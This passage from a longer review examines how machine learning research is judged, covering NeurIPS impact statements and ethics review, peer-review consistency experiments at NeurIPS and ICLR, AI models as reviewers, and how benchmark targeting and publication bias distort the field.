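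Twelve years later, Wagstaff co-wrote *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), which returned to these problems. The team concluded that machine learning had had limited tangible impact on health care despite great technical progress, partly because the research community rewards technical novelty. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, since it rests on a narrative review and the team's own experience.

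They proposed four new challenges for health care:

- A model at an American urban hospital identifies high-risk pregnancies, recommends interventions and at least halves the gap in maternal deaths between Black and white patients.
- A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate keeps at least 95 per cent of its accuracy and its effect on deaths for ten years, in every demographic group.
- A chest X-ray model has a significant clinical impact in urban and rural hospitals in three countries in sub-Saharan Africa.
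- Doctors regularly consult a language model for a second opinion, and more than 90 per cent are satisfied with its usefulness, across several health systems in varied social and economic conditions.

These challenges improve on the 2012 list by specifying who should benefit and, in one case, for how long. But the first could be met if more white patients died, since that would also narrow the gap. The last measures doctors' satisfaction, which is another proxy for patients' health. The ten-year challenge is also badly suited to conferences, which have to decide on a paper within months, and to doctoral students, who can't easily wait ten years for a result.

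The focus on particular groups matters because a system can help some people at the expense of others. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past spending on patients as a proxy for their health needs, which put Black patients at a further disadvantage. A total in dollars or lives can hide such harm. If an insurer saves $100 million by using a program that refuses more claims, it may have met Wagstaff's second challenge, but some of the savings may have come from people who needed the money.

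### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required each paper to include a section on its possible positive and negative consequences for society. Authors of very theoretical work could write that the section did not apply to their work. The section didn't count towards the page limit.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and covered subjects including misuse, fairness and energy use. Some members of the GPT-3 team had worked mainly on the analysis behind that statement.

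About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, including 25 per cent of theory papers and 2 per cent of applications papers. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opting out. Counting none of the 74 would lower the overall rate to about 7 per cent, and counting all of them would raise it to about 11 per cent. It is perhaps more surprising that three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of statement, when their authors could easily have avoided writing one.

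Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, since someone can describe a benefit to cancer patients without using a positive word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that some authors omitted negative effects, denied that there were any or mentioned them only briefly.

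The authors had little reason to do more. NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements and gave limited guidance, and some authors may have confused them with the impact sections of grant applications, which are expected to advertise benefits. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part. One year's statements can't show whether authors would have improved with practice and better examples.

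NeurIPS dropped its compulsory section on societal impact in 2021. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. A new checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for something else.

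NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026, but not a separate impact section. The current version, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), covers positive as well as negative effects. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" should explain why. NeurIPS expects much of the work to be foundational, but wants authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use.

Authors can satisfy this requirement by saying very little. *ModHiFi* (2025), which is about modifying trained models, answers "no" because the research is foundational and not tied to any application. *MLE Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that do machine learning engineering, also answers "no". It explains that it discusses benefits but doesn't give an equally concrete account of risks such as unsafe changes to models, greater use of computing power and unequal effects on users. A reviewer learns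 more from this candid answer than from an unexplained "yes". Two examples can't show how most authors respond, and finding out is now harder because authors may discuss impact anywhere in a paper.

### How ethics review works in 2026

Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers should not usually reject a paper because its authors answered "no" to a checklist question, and should reward authors for being open about possible harm. Reviewers or area chairs can refer a paper to an ethics committee if they think it may violate the conference's code of ethics. The code covers matters such as privacy, discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of research participants.

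Ethics reviewers write comments, and the authors can reply. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair then consider the comments. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection process, can reject one on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

Ethical problems can also affect a paper's ordinary score. The handbook gives "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason for a strong reject. If a paper fails to discuss how people could misuse its method, the area chair may ask for a revision or reject it. Under the handbook, reviewers should not lower their score for a major concern until the ethics committee has examined it.

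These procedures are mainly designed to catch harm. The review form has no separate rating for benefit to society, although since 2026 authors can label a paper "Use-Inspired" if its main contribution comes from a real-world use. A reviewer who thinks a paper will save lives can say so under significance, which also covers every other reason a paper might matter.

### The values in influential papers

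Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined what researchers emphasised before these rules existed. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values expressed in them, defining a value as any property that a paper presents as desirable in research. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights, and added other values they found in the papers.

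Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the papers, generalisation in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. The team also classified how each paper dealt with society:

| Need in society | Papers | Negative effects | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68 | Not mentioned | 98 |
| Mentioned, but connection not justified | 17 | Mentioned, but not discussed | 1 |
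| Connection partly justified | 11 | Discussed | 1 |
| Connection rigorously justified | 4 | Discussed in a way that adds to understanding | 0 |

The 98 papers that didn't mention negative effects included work on identifying people in images and swapping faces in videos, where the potential for misuse was already well known.

Two people independently labelled 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (kappa 0.45), but better on the two classifications in the table (kappas 0.60 and 0.79). One category contains 98 papers, so a few labelling mistakes would hardly change the conclusion about negative effects.

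The choice of papers matters more, because very highly cited papers often present general methods, and someone who develops a general method has less reason to mention a particular need than someone who predicts floods. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these shape the field, and don't claim that they are typical. All the papers also predate the 2020 requirement, so the study can't show whether the requirement changed anything.

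Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power. Authors usually present efficiency as a way to train larger models, and only 15 per cent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. The concern is reasonable, but how researchers describe their work is weak evidence of who eventually benefits from it. A faster method can help a student with one computer even if its inventors wrote only about larger models.

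*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that covers far more papers in much less depth. It uses word lists to detect ten values, including implications for society, in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision researchers particularly emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Across the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade, but this may only mean that researchers began to advertise their work more explicitly. Word lists may also be poor at detecting concern about society, since Birhane and colleagues found that automatic labelling missed values expressed in subtle ways. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) examines the reasons that medical imaging researchers give for using or avoiding large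 general-purpose models.

### Should reviewers judge impact?

One argument against asking reviewers to assess societal impact is that they lack the expertise. A specialist in neural networks may not know whether an earlier sepsis warning would change a patient's treatment. Even doctors needed a trial with thousands of patients to learn whether the electrocardiogram warnings saved lives, and a reviewer has only a few hours and cannot run a trial.

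Reviewers would also have to predict the harms and benefits of uses that nobody has planned. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks included small generated pictures, such as handwritten digits, and its reviewers could hardly have been expected to foresee the fake videos that people later made with related techniques. Even if they had, they would still have had to weigh the harm from those videos against every good use of the same idea.

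Reviewers may also disagree politically. Suppose a paper improves the recognition of faces at a distance. One reviewer thinks of finding lost children, and another of police identifying protesters. They could agree about how likely each use is and still disagree about whether the paper does more good than harm. Measuring impact in real units doesn't remove the problem. *Matter over Mind in Machine Learning* (2013), a friendly reply to Wagstaff from the software company BigML, suggests measures such as "gallons of water sanitized" and "doses of vaccine distributed", but a reviewer with room for one paper would still have to decide how many gallons are worth one dose.

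The main argument on the other side is that reviewers already favour some people's interests when they rank methods by accuracy. Birhane and colleagues point out that researchers normally average correctness over all examples and give each one equal weight, without discussing the choice. Suppose a medical test set contains 900 patients from one group and 100 from another:

| | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Overall accuracy |
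|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Model B | 92% | 85% | 91.3% |

Model A leads the ranking by 0.2 points, but it is wrong about 40 per cent of the smaller group, compared with 15 per cent for Model B. If the two groups counted equally, Model B would lead by 88.5 to 77.5. A reviewer who prefers Model A for its higher score has accepted, perhaps without noticing, a judgement about how much errors in each group matter.

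The choice of which answers count as correct can have similar effects. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a study by Pierson and colleagues of programs that read knee X-rays. Researchers usually train such programs to match radiologists' ratings of arthritis severity. Pierson and colleagues instead trained theirs to predict how much pain patients reported, which eliminated racial disparities in how the X-rays were assessed. A program trained and tested on radiologists' ratings could have scored very well while reproducing those disparities.

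*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the rise of deep learning to argue that social and political values help determine which kinds of model the field pursues. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) agrees with Karl and colleagues that the emphasis on performance reinforces itself.

These arguments show that leaving impact out of a review isn't neutral, but not that three anonymous reviewers are the right people to decide what is good for society. Reviewers can deal with the problem in the table by asking for each group's results, which takes no special knowledge of medicine or politics. They can also ask for evidence of a claimed social benefit, as they would for any other claim. Where a value judgement is unavoidable, a conference can make it openly and in advance. NeurIPS does this when it refuses research whose primary goal is to make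 weapons more lethal. Some researchers will disagree with that rule, but they know about it before they submit, and it doesn't depend on which reviewers they get.

When impact is the purpose of a paper, reviewers can judge it in more detail. Rudin and Wagstaff, in *Machine Learning for Science and Society*, asked reviewers for a journal's special issue to score a project's achieved impact and its potential impact separately, each from 0 to 10. Reviewers also had to say whom the work affected, whether experts in the relevant field had confirmed its value and whether anyone was using it. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) similarly recommends giving credit to new methods that could very plausibly improve practice, even if the same team doesn't put them to use, while demanding more rigorous evaluation of methods already in use. Separate scores keep reviewers from treating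 a promising idea as a proven benefit. They would be less useful for a whole conference, where a good theorem might have no impact yet and a potential impact that nobody could estimate.

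## How reliable reviewers' judgements are

Reviewers' ratings can make up for what a benchmark score leaves out only if they depend more on the paper than on who reviews it. NeurIPS has tested this twice by giving the same papers to two independent groups of reviewers.

### One paper, two committees

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014, and returned to its data seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and formed two committees to review them. Each of these papers went through the whole process twice, and its authors wrote two separate replies. In all, 166 papers completed both reviews:

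| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 per cent. (The main text gives 25.0 per cent, but the appendix has the right figure.) If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent, so the actual disagreement was about a third lower than chance would produce.

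People were upset that a paper accepted by one committee had only about a 50 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. If acceptance had been random, the chance would have been 25 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is a rough estimate because each committee accepted so few papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 64 per cent.

### How much of a rating is personal opinion

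To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, into three parts:

rating = shared quality + reviewer's offset + personal opinion

A reviewer's rating of a paper can be split into three parts. Shared quality is the part common to all the paper's reviewers, and the offset is how generous the reviewer is with every paper. Personal opinion is what remains, the reviewer's own view of this particular paper. The variances of these parts, estimated from about 6,000 ratings, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively.

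The chairs could correct for the offset, because a reviewer who rates everything low is easy to spot. The remaining variation in ratings comes almost equally from papers' quality and reviewers' opinions. A reviewer's opinion typically moves a rating up or down by about 1.1 points, and a paper's quality typically differs from the average by about the same amount.

Under this model, two reviewers' corrected ratings of the same paper should have a correlation of

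1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

Averaging three ratings divides the variance of personal opinion by three, so the averages of two three-person committees should agree better:

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The correlation between the two committees' averages was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. This is about three standard errors below the 0.75 predicted for averages. Cortes and Lawrence call the result consistent with 0.50, but 0.50 is the prediction for single reviewers.

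The appendix points to a possible reason, which is that the model treats reviewers' personal opinions of a paper as independent. If an area chair chose three reviewers with similar tastes, or the reviewers influenced one another, they would share opinions that the other committee didn't, and the model would count those opinions as quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes this problem in ratings from ICLR, where reviewers' ratings move closer together during discussion. Discussion may not be the cause here, though, because the appendix links to an account of the model dated 2 August 2014, two days before authors began replying to their reviews.

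Late reviews may also have reduced agreement between the committees. The appendix shows that the correlation between the committees started high, fell as the chairs chased missing reviews, and recovered during the discussion. Late reviews were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous. But with so few papers, the changes in correlation could be noise.

If averages of three ratings correlate at 0.55 between the two committees, single ratings correlate at 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55), or 0.29. About 70 per cent of the variance in a single rating would then be opinion that the other committee didn't share, rather than the 50 per cent that Cortes and Lawrence report.

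### Ratings and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence compared the average rating of each of the 414 accepted papers with the logarithm of its citation count in 2021, seven years after acceptance. They used the logarithm to keep a few hugely cited papers from dominating the result. The correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so they found no sign that higher-rated papers had more influence.

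Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. The correlation for the traced papers was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Part of that contrast is a statistical effect called range restriction. Accepted papers all have high ratings, so the ratings differ little, and everything else that affects citations matters more by comparison. If r is the correlation in the whole pool, and u is the spread of ratings in the selected group divided by the spread in the pool, the correlation within the group is

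r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose ratings follow a bell curve, their correlation with citations across the whole pool is 0.30, and the conference accepts the top quarter by rating. The accepted papers' ratings then have about half the spread of the pool's (u = 0.49), and their correlation with citations falls to 0.15. Among the rejected papers, u is 0.73 and the correlation is 0.22, the same correlation Cortes and Lawrence found. Reviewers could be equally good at judging strong and weak papers and still produce much of the difference between the two groups' correlations. The observed correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is about two standard errors below 0.15, so range restriction may not explain all of the difference.

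Citations are also a proxy. They don't show whether a company or a government used the work, researchers cite some papers to criticise them, and papers on popular topics have more potential citers. Acceptance also brings attention, which is why Cortes and Lawrence analysed accepted and rejected papers separately. Combining the two groups produces a much stronger correlation between reviewers' scores and citations, but nobody can say how much of it comes from the reviewers' foresight rather than the publicity. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, take a more favourable view of the 2014 evidence. They think reviewers' scores correlate moderately well with each other and with citations, and that rewarding reviewers for careful work might improve both.

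Two other answers on the 2014 review form predicted citations better than the overall rating did. Reviewers' answers about whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also get more citations.

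### The experiment repeated in 2021

Submissions to NeurIPS then grew more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become more random. The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment to find out whether they had. This time nobody told the committees about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers.

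The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent, while a lottery with the same acceptance rate would have given 35.1 per cent. Both accepted 99 papers. Again, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The 23.0 per cent figure slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreements the 118 papers, out of 882, that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, as Huang points out, the rate is 26.6 per cent. Both rates are close to the 2014 rate, so the conference's growth had not made its decisions noticeably more arbitrary.

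Most of the disagreement seems to have been about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the replies, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45 per cent the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7 per cent the chair thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

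The committees disagreed even about the very best work. One recommended 29 papers for the conference's two highest honours and the other recommended 25, with only three in common. A more selective conference would therefore probably be more arbitrary. In a separate survey of the same year's authors, co-authors who ranked papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, which suggests that carelessness isn't the only reason reviewers disagree.

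Beygelzimer and colleagues could measure one flaw in the experiment. Authors knew they had two sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only to the more favourable set. This may have made some committees disagree more than they otherwise would have.

### What ICLR's public ratings show

NeurIPS has to review hundreds of papers twice to run such an experiment. ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can estimate how a second committee would have decided. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) makes this estimate for the 2023 to 2027 conferences, using the ratings reviewers gave before or near the start of discussion.

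In their model, each rating is the paper's quality plus a random error drawn separately for each review. They fitted the size of the error to each year's ratings, then simulated a conference that accepted the 32 per cent of papers with the highest average rating and broke ties at random. In the table, a paper "belongs" if it is in the top 32 per cent by quality.

| Conference | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong | Top-tenth papers rejected |
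|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less over time, at least up to 2025, with the variance among their ratings falling from 2.27 to 2.05. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as reviewers gave fewer clear accepts and more ratings near the borderline. This is another case of range restriction, and the ratings can't show whether the papers had become more alike in quality or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

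In 2027, ICLR collected about three reviews per paper, down from about four, on a scale with four levels instead of six. According to the simulation, these two changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points by which the share of deserving papers fell that year. Going back to the 2026 number of reviews would recover only about half of the loss and would take about 50 more working years of reviewers' time in total.

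"Quality" in this model means whatever the reviewers' ratings of a paper have in common, so a prejudice they all shared would count as quality. The simulation also bases decisions only on first ratings, whereas real conferences also have author replies, discussion and area chairs.

Huang instead used the final ratings of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. One statistical model separated quality from reviewers' opinions, and another estimated how ratings had turned into decisions. For every paper that had received a decision, Huang then simulated two committees, each with as many reviewers as ICLR used that year. The two committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear trend over time.

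Huang tested the method under the conditions of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement, compared with the observed 26.6 per cent, so the method probably overstates how consistent reviewing is. Allowing for some randomness in area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7 per cent. Reviewing could still be much noisier than the method suggests, because a model with far less reliable reviewers also gave a prediction compatible with the experiment.

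The two ICLR studies conflict less than they seem to, since Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final ratings. Initial ratings have become less informative, while ratings after discussion look about as consistent as in earlier years. But higher agreement after discussion may not mean that reviewers are judging papers better. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 for initial ratings to 0.33 for final ratings, mostly because reviewers who had given low ratings raised them. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a discussion in which ratings changed much as they really had, but reviewers learned nothing new about the papers. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent.

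Real discussions can correct misunderstandings, so they may do better than this. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, though, discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

The same rating can also mean different things in different parts of the field. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 by research topic and compared papers with the same average rating. Among papers rated about 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6 per cent in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6 per cent in the five with the lowest.

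This eightfold difference is an extreme case. Each topic had only around 80 papers at that rating, so even if topic made no difference, chance alone would produce acceptance rates of roughly 39 per cent for the top five topics and 20 per cent for the bottom five. The comparison also mixes years in which the same rating led to different decisions. In 2026 alone, the typical gap between two topics at that rating was about six percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic helped to predict its acceptance even after allowing for its rating and year, though the statistical evidence was not overwhelming.

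The gaps don't prove that area chairs were unfair. Reviewers in one area may be harsher than in another, and a chair who knows this should accept papers in the harsher area with lower ratings. But ICLR doesn't record such adjustments, so an outsider can't tell a sensible correction from favouritism towards a fashionable topic.

### Whether AI models judge better

An AI model can apply the same instructions to every submission, but that may not solve the problem of clashing opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research ideas. A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in that field rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher out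 of five. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used ratings by other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These ratings favoured the same proposal as the first researcher did in 77 per cent of the 85 pairs where a comparison was possible.

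That figure overstates how reliable human judgement usually is, because the benchmark keeps only clear cases. Researchers agreed with each other on 53 per cent of comparisons, barely more than chance, before discussion and without any selection for confidence. The 60 and 77 per cent figures also measure agreement with one person's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

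The test covered models released from late 2025 to the summer of 2026, and even the latest scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Fable 5 improved when it could reason for longer, from 48 per cent at low effort to 60 per cent at maximum effort. But the test used only 92 pairs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

AI reviewers aren't perfectly consistent either. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, reviewed each paper ten times and gave identical scores on only 56.5 per cent of them. Averaging repeated reviews would reduce this noise, but not any bias that the model shows every time.

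AI models seem to be better at writing reviews than at choosing between papers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), AI-written reviews of journal articles beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct. Other comparisons are mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A review can contain many useful suggestions without being a reliable guide to whether the paper is important. Turner (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, arguing that AI can help to improve papers but that deciding what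 to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

Many reviewers use AI. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the detection company Pangram classified 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. If several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, they may all repeat its mistakes.

So far there is little evidence that letting reviewers use AI changes decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule banning language models and others to a rule allowing limited help. The rule had almost no effect on ratings, confidence or decisions, although reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a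 model anyway, so the experiment measures the effect of the rule better than the effect of AI help on reviews.

NeurIPS designed a closer test for 2026. In the plan described in *AI reviewing experiment*, some volunteers use a language model with minimal guidance and others use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. This should show whether area chairs find AI-assisted reviews better. To learn whether AI help makes decisions more reliable, NeurIPS would also have to send the same papers to two committees.

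### Using the score and the panel together

Two committees that accepted papers strictly by benchmark score would always agree. This consistency is some support for using the score, but Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistency doesn't imply correctness, since two committees could agree just as perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because authors whose paper is wrongly rejected can try again elsewhere. If every committee made the same mistake, a certain kind of paper would never be accepted.

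Ignoring the score entirely would also waste information. Karl and colleagues agree that a paper that beats the state of the art is likely to have more impact, on average, than one that doesn't. But they object to relying on this too heavily, which they compare to a machine learning model that uses only one noisy feature when it could use all the available ones.

Some invented numbers show how much the extra features could be worth. Suppose a paper's benchmark score has a correlation of 0.4 with its true worth, a panel's average rating has a correlation of 0.6, and their errors are independent. For each source, r² / (1 − r²) gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise. These strengths add up:

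0.16/0.84 + 0.36/0.64 = 0.19 + 0.56 = 0.75

The best weighted combination then correlates with true worth at √(0.75 / 1.75), or about 0.66, which is higher than for either source alone. It gives the panel about twice as much influence as the score.

Now suppose authors learn that the score matters. They tune harder, choose favourable datasets and drop projects that don't produce a winning score. Scores rise for reasons unrelated to worth, and their correlation with worth falls to 0.2. The best combination of the score and the panel's judgement now has a correlation with worth of only 0.61, and it gives the panel more than four times as much weight as the score.

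| Situation | Correlation with true worth |
|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0.60 |
| Panel and score, before authors target the score | 0.66 |
| Panel and score, after authors target it, with new weights | 0.61 |
| Panel and score, after authors target it, with the old weights | just under 0.60 |

The score still adds information after authors start to target it, but very little. If reviewers keep giving it the same weight, they do slightly worse than if they had ignored it.

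The panel's contribution depends on how independent its errors are of the score's. If the errors were independent, the score and the panel's ratings in the first case would correlate at only 0.24. If reviewers formed their opinions largely from the results table, that figure might rise to 0.6. The combination would then reach only 0.60, even with the panel as accurate as before and no one gaming the score, because the panel's ratings would already contain nearly everything the score could add.

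## Judging and rewarding work that does not raise the score

Once authors aim for a high score, the score becomes a worse guide to what their papers are worth. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it to control the economy.

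Researchers targeted ImageNet for years, and its ranking of models still held on new photographs. But when researchers target a benchmark, higher accuracy becomes weaker evidence that a paper contains something worth knowing, because a good idea is only one of several ways to get a record score.

### The cost of missing failures

Suppose 20 teams independently try the same idea, which doesn't work. If each team's test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false improvement, the chance that at least one team finds one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If that team publishes and the others move on, a reader of the literature finds one success and no failures. This is publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones. Researchers have studied it in medicine for decades. Karl and colleagues credit Boulesteix and colleagues (2015) with first formalising it for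 research on computational methods.

Even if no team gets a lucky result, the next one may spend months on the same dead end. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a program that learns by trial and error but never receives negative feedback. Researchers in some other sciences reduce this waste through preregistration, publicly describing a study before they carry it out. Preregistration is uncommon in machine learning, perhaps because researchers change their plans so often.

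Not publishing failures can also be rational. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which competing researchers are themselves better off if everyone publishes failures, unless the competition is close to winner-takes-all, like a race for a patent. Competing for the top of a leaderboard can be much like such a race, since a team that reports a failed approach saves its rivals time.

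A researcher could spend half a year rebuilding ten existing methods and testing them fairly, which would help everyone who has to choose between them. But they would have a much better chance of publishing if they spent that time on a new method, so replication suffers.

Where bigger models reliably score higher, researchers also need large computing budgets to compete. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. When a paper makes a claim about very large models, this gap is a problem for funders, and reviewers shouldn't lower their standards of evidence because some laboratories are poor. But that doesn't justify demanding large models when a small one would show the effect just as clearly.

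New approaches have a further handicap, because their rivals have often had years of tuning. Suppose an established type of network scored 85 per cent when it was new and scores 92 per cent after ten years of refinement by thousands of people. A new type that scores 88 per cent at its first attempt loses by four points, although it started three points higher than its rival did. It may never catch up, since many methods start well and then stop improving. But the four-point gap reflects the amount of work people have put into each network as well as the quality of the two ideas.

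### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson argue that these incentives helped turn AI research into a monoculture. They estimated how often researchers published on different machine learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Before 2012, several families of methods were popular in turn. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, which people can inspect, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, followed by support vector machines and then by more flexible Bayesian models. All were reasonably competitive in accuracy. In 2013, publications on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply. Work on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

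They blame this partly on the caution that benchmarks encourage. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the model that holds the current record. Companies similarly had reason to keep enlarging their networks because the gains were predictable. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas nobody can predict when an intellectual breakthrough will come.

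Researchers also changed how they presented results. Papers once commonly included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data looked good. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced them. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does very well in such tables, but in its original form, doubling the length of the text quadruples part of the computation.

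Koch and Peterson also give the best reply to their own complaint. They conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted narrow tests and goals set by outsiders.

Koch and Peterson's publication counts can't settle whether a more varied field would have done better, because researchers would also have left the older methods if neural networks were simply more promising. They explain that the other methods couldn't make such good use of graphics cards and huge datasets, and a benchmark only revealed that difference. The evidence that benchmarks made the switch fast and thorough is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made the field miss something better.

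The main danger of a research monoculture is that its one approach may stop working. François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for neural networks, told Koch and Peterson that enlarging networks had been giving diminishing returns for years. But progress seems to have sped up since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

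### What a gain shows when an agent can search for it

If AI systems can easily find improvements, a higher score is weaker evidence that the researchers had a good idea. Several experiments in 2026 tested how easily AI systems can find them.

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI coding agents on 90 problems from papers in Nature-family journals, in areas such as protein biology and molecular design. The agents were given each paper's data and scoring rule, but not its method. They had four hours per problem, at most one graphics processor and no web search. The best of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published score on 47.8 per cent of the problems. It beat the published score by more than 10 per cent on 17.8 per cent of the problems.

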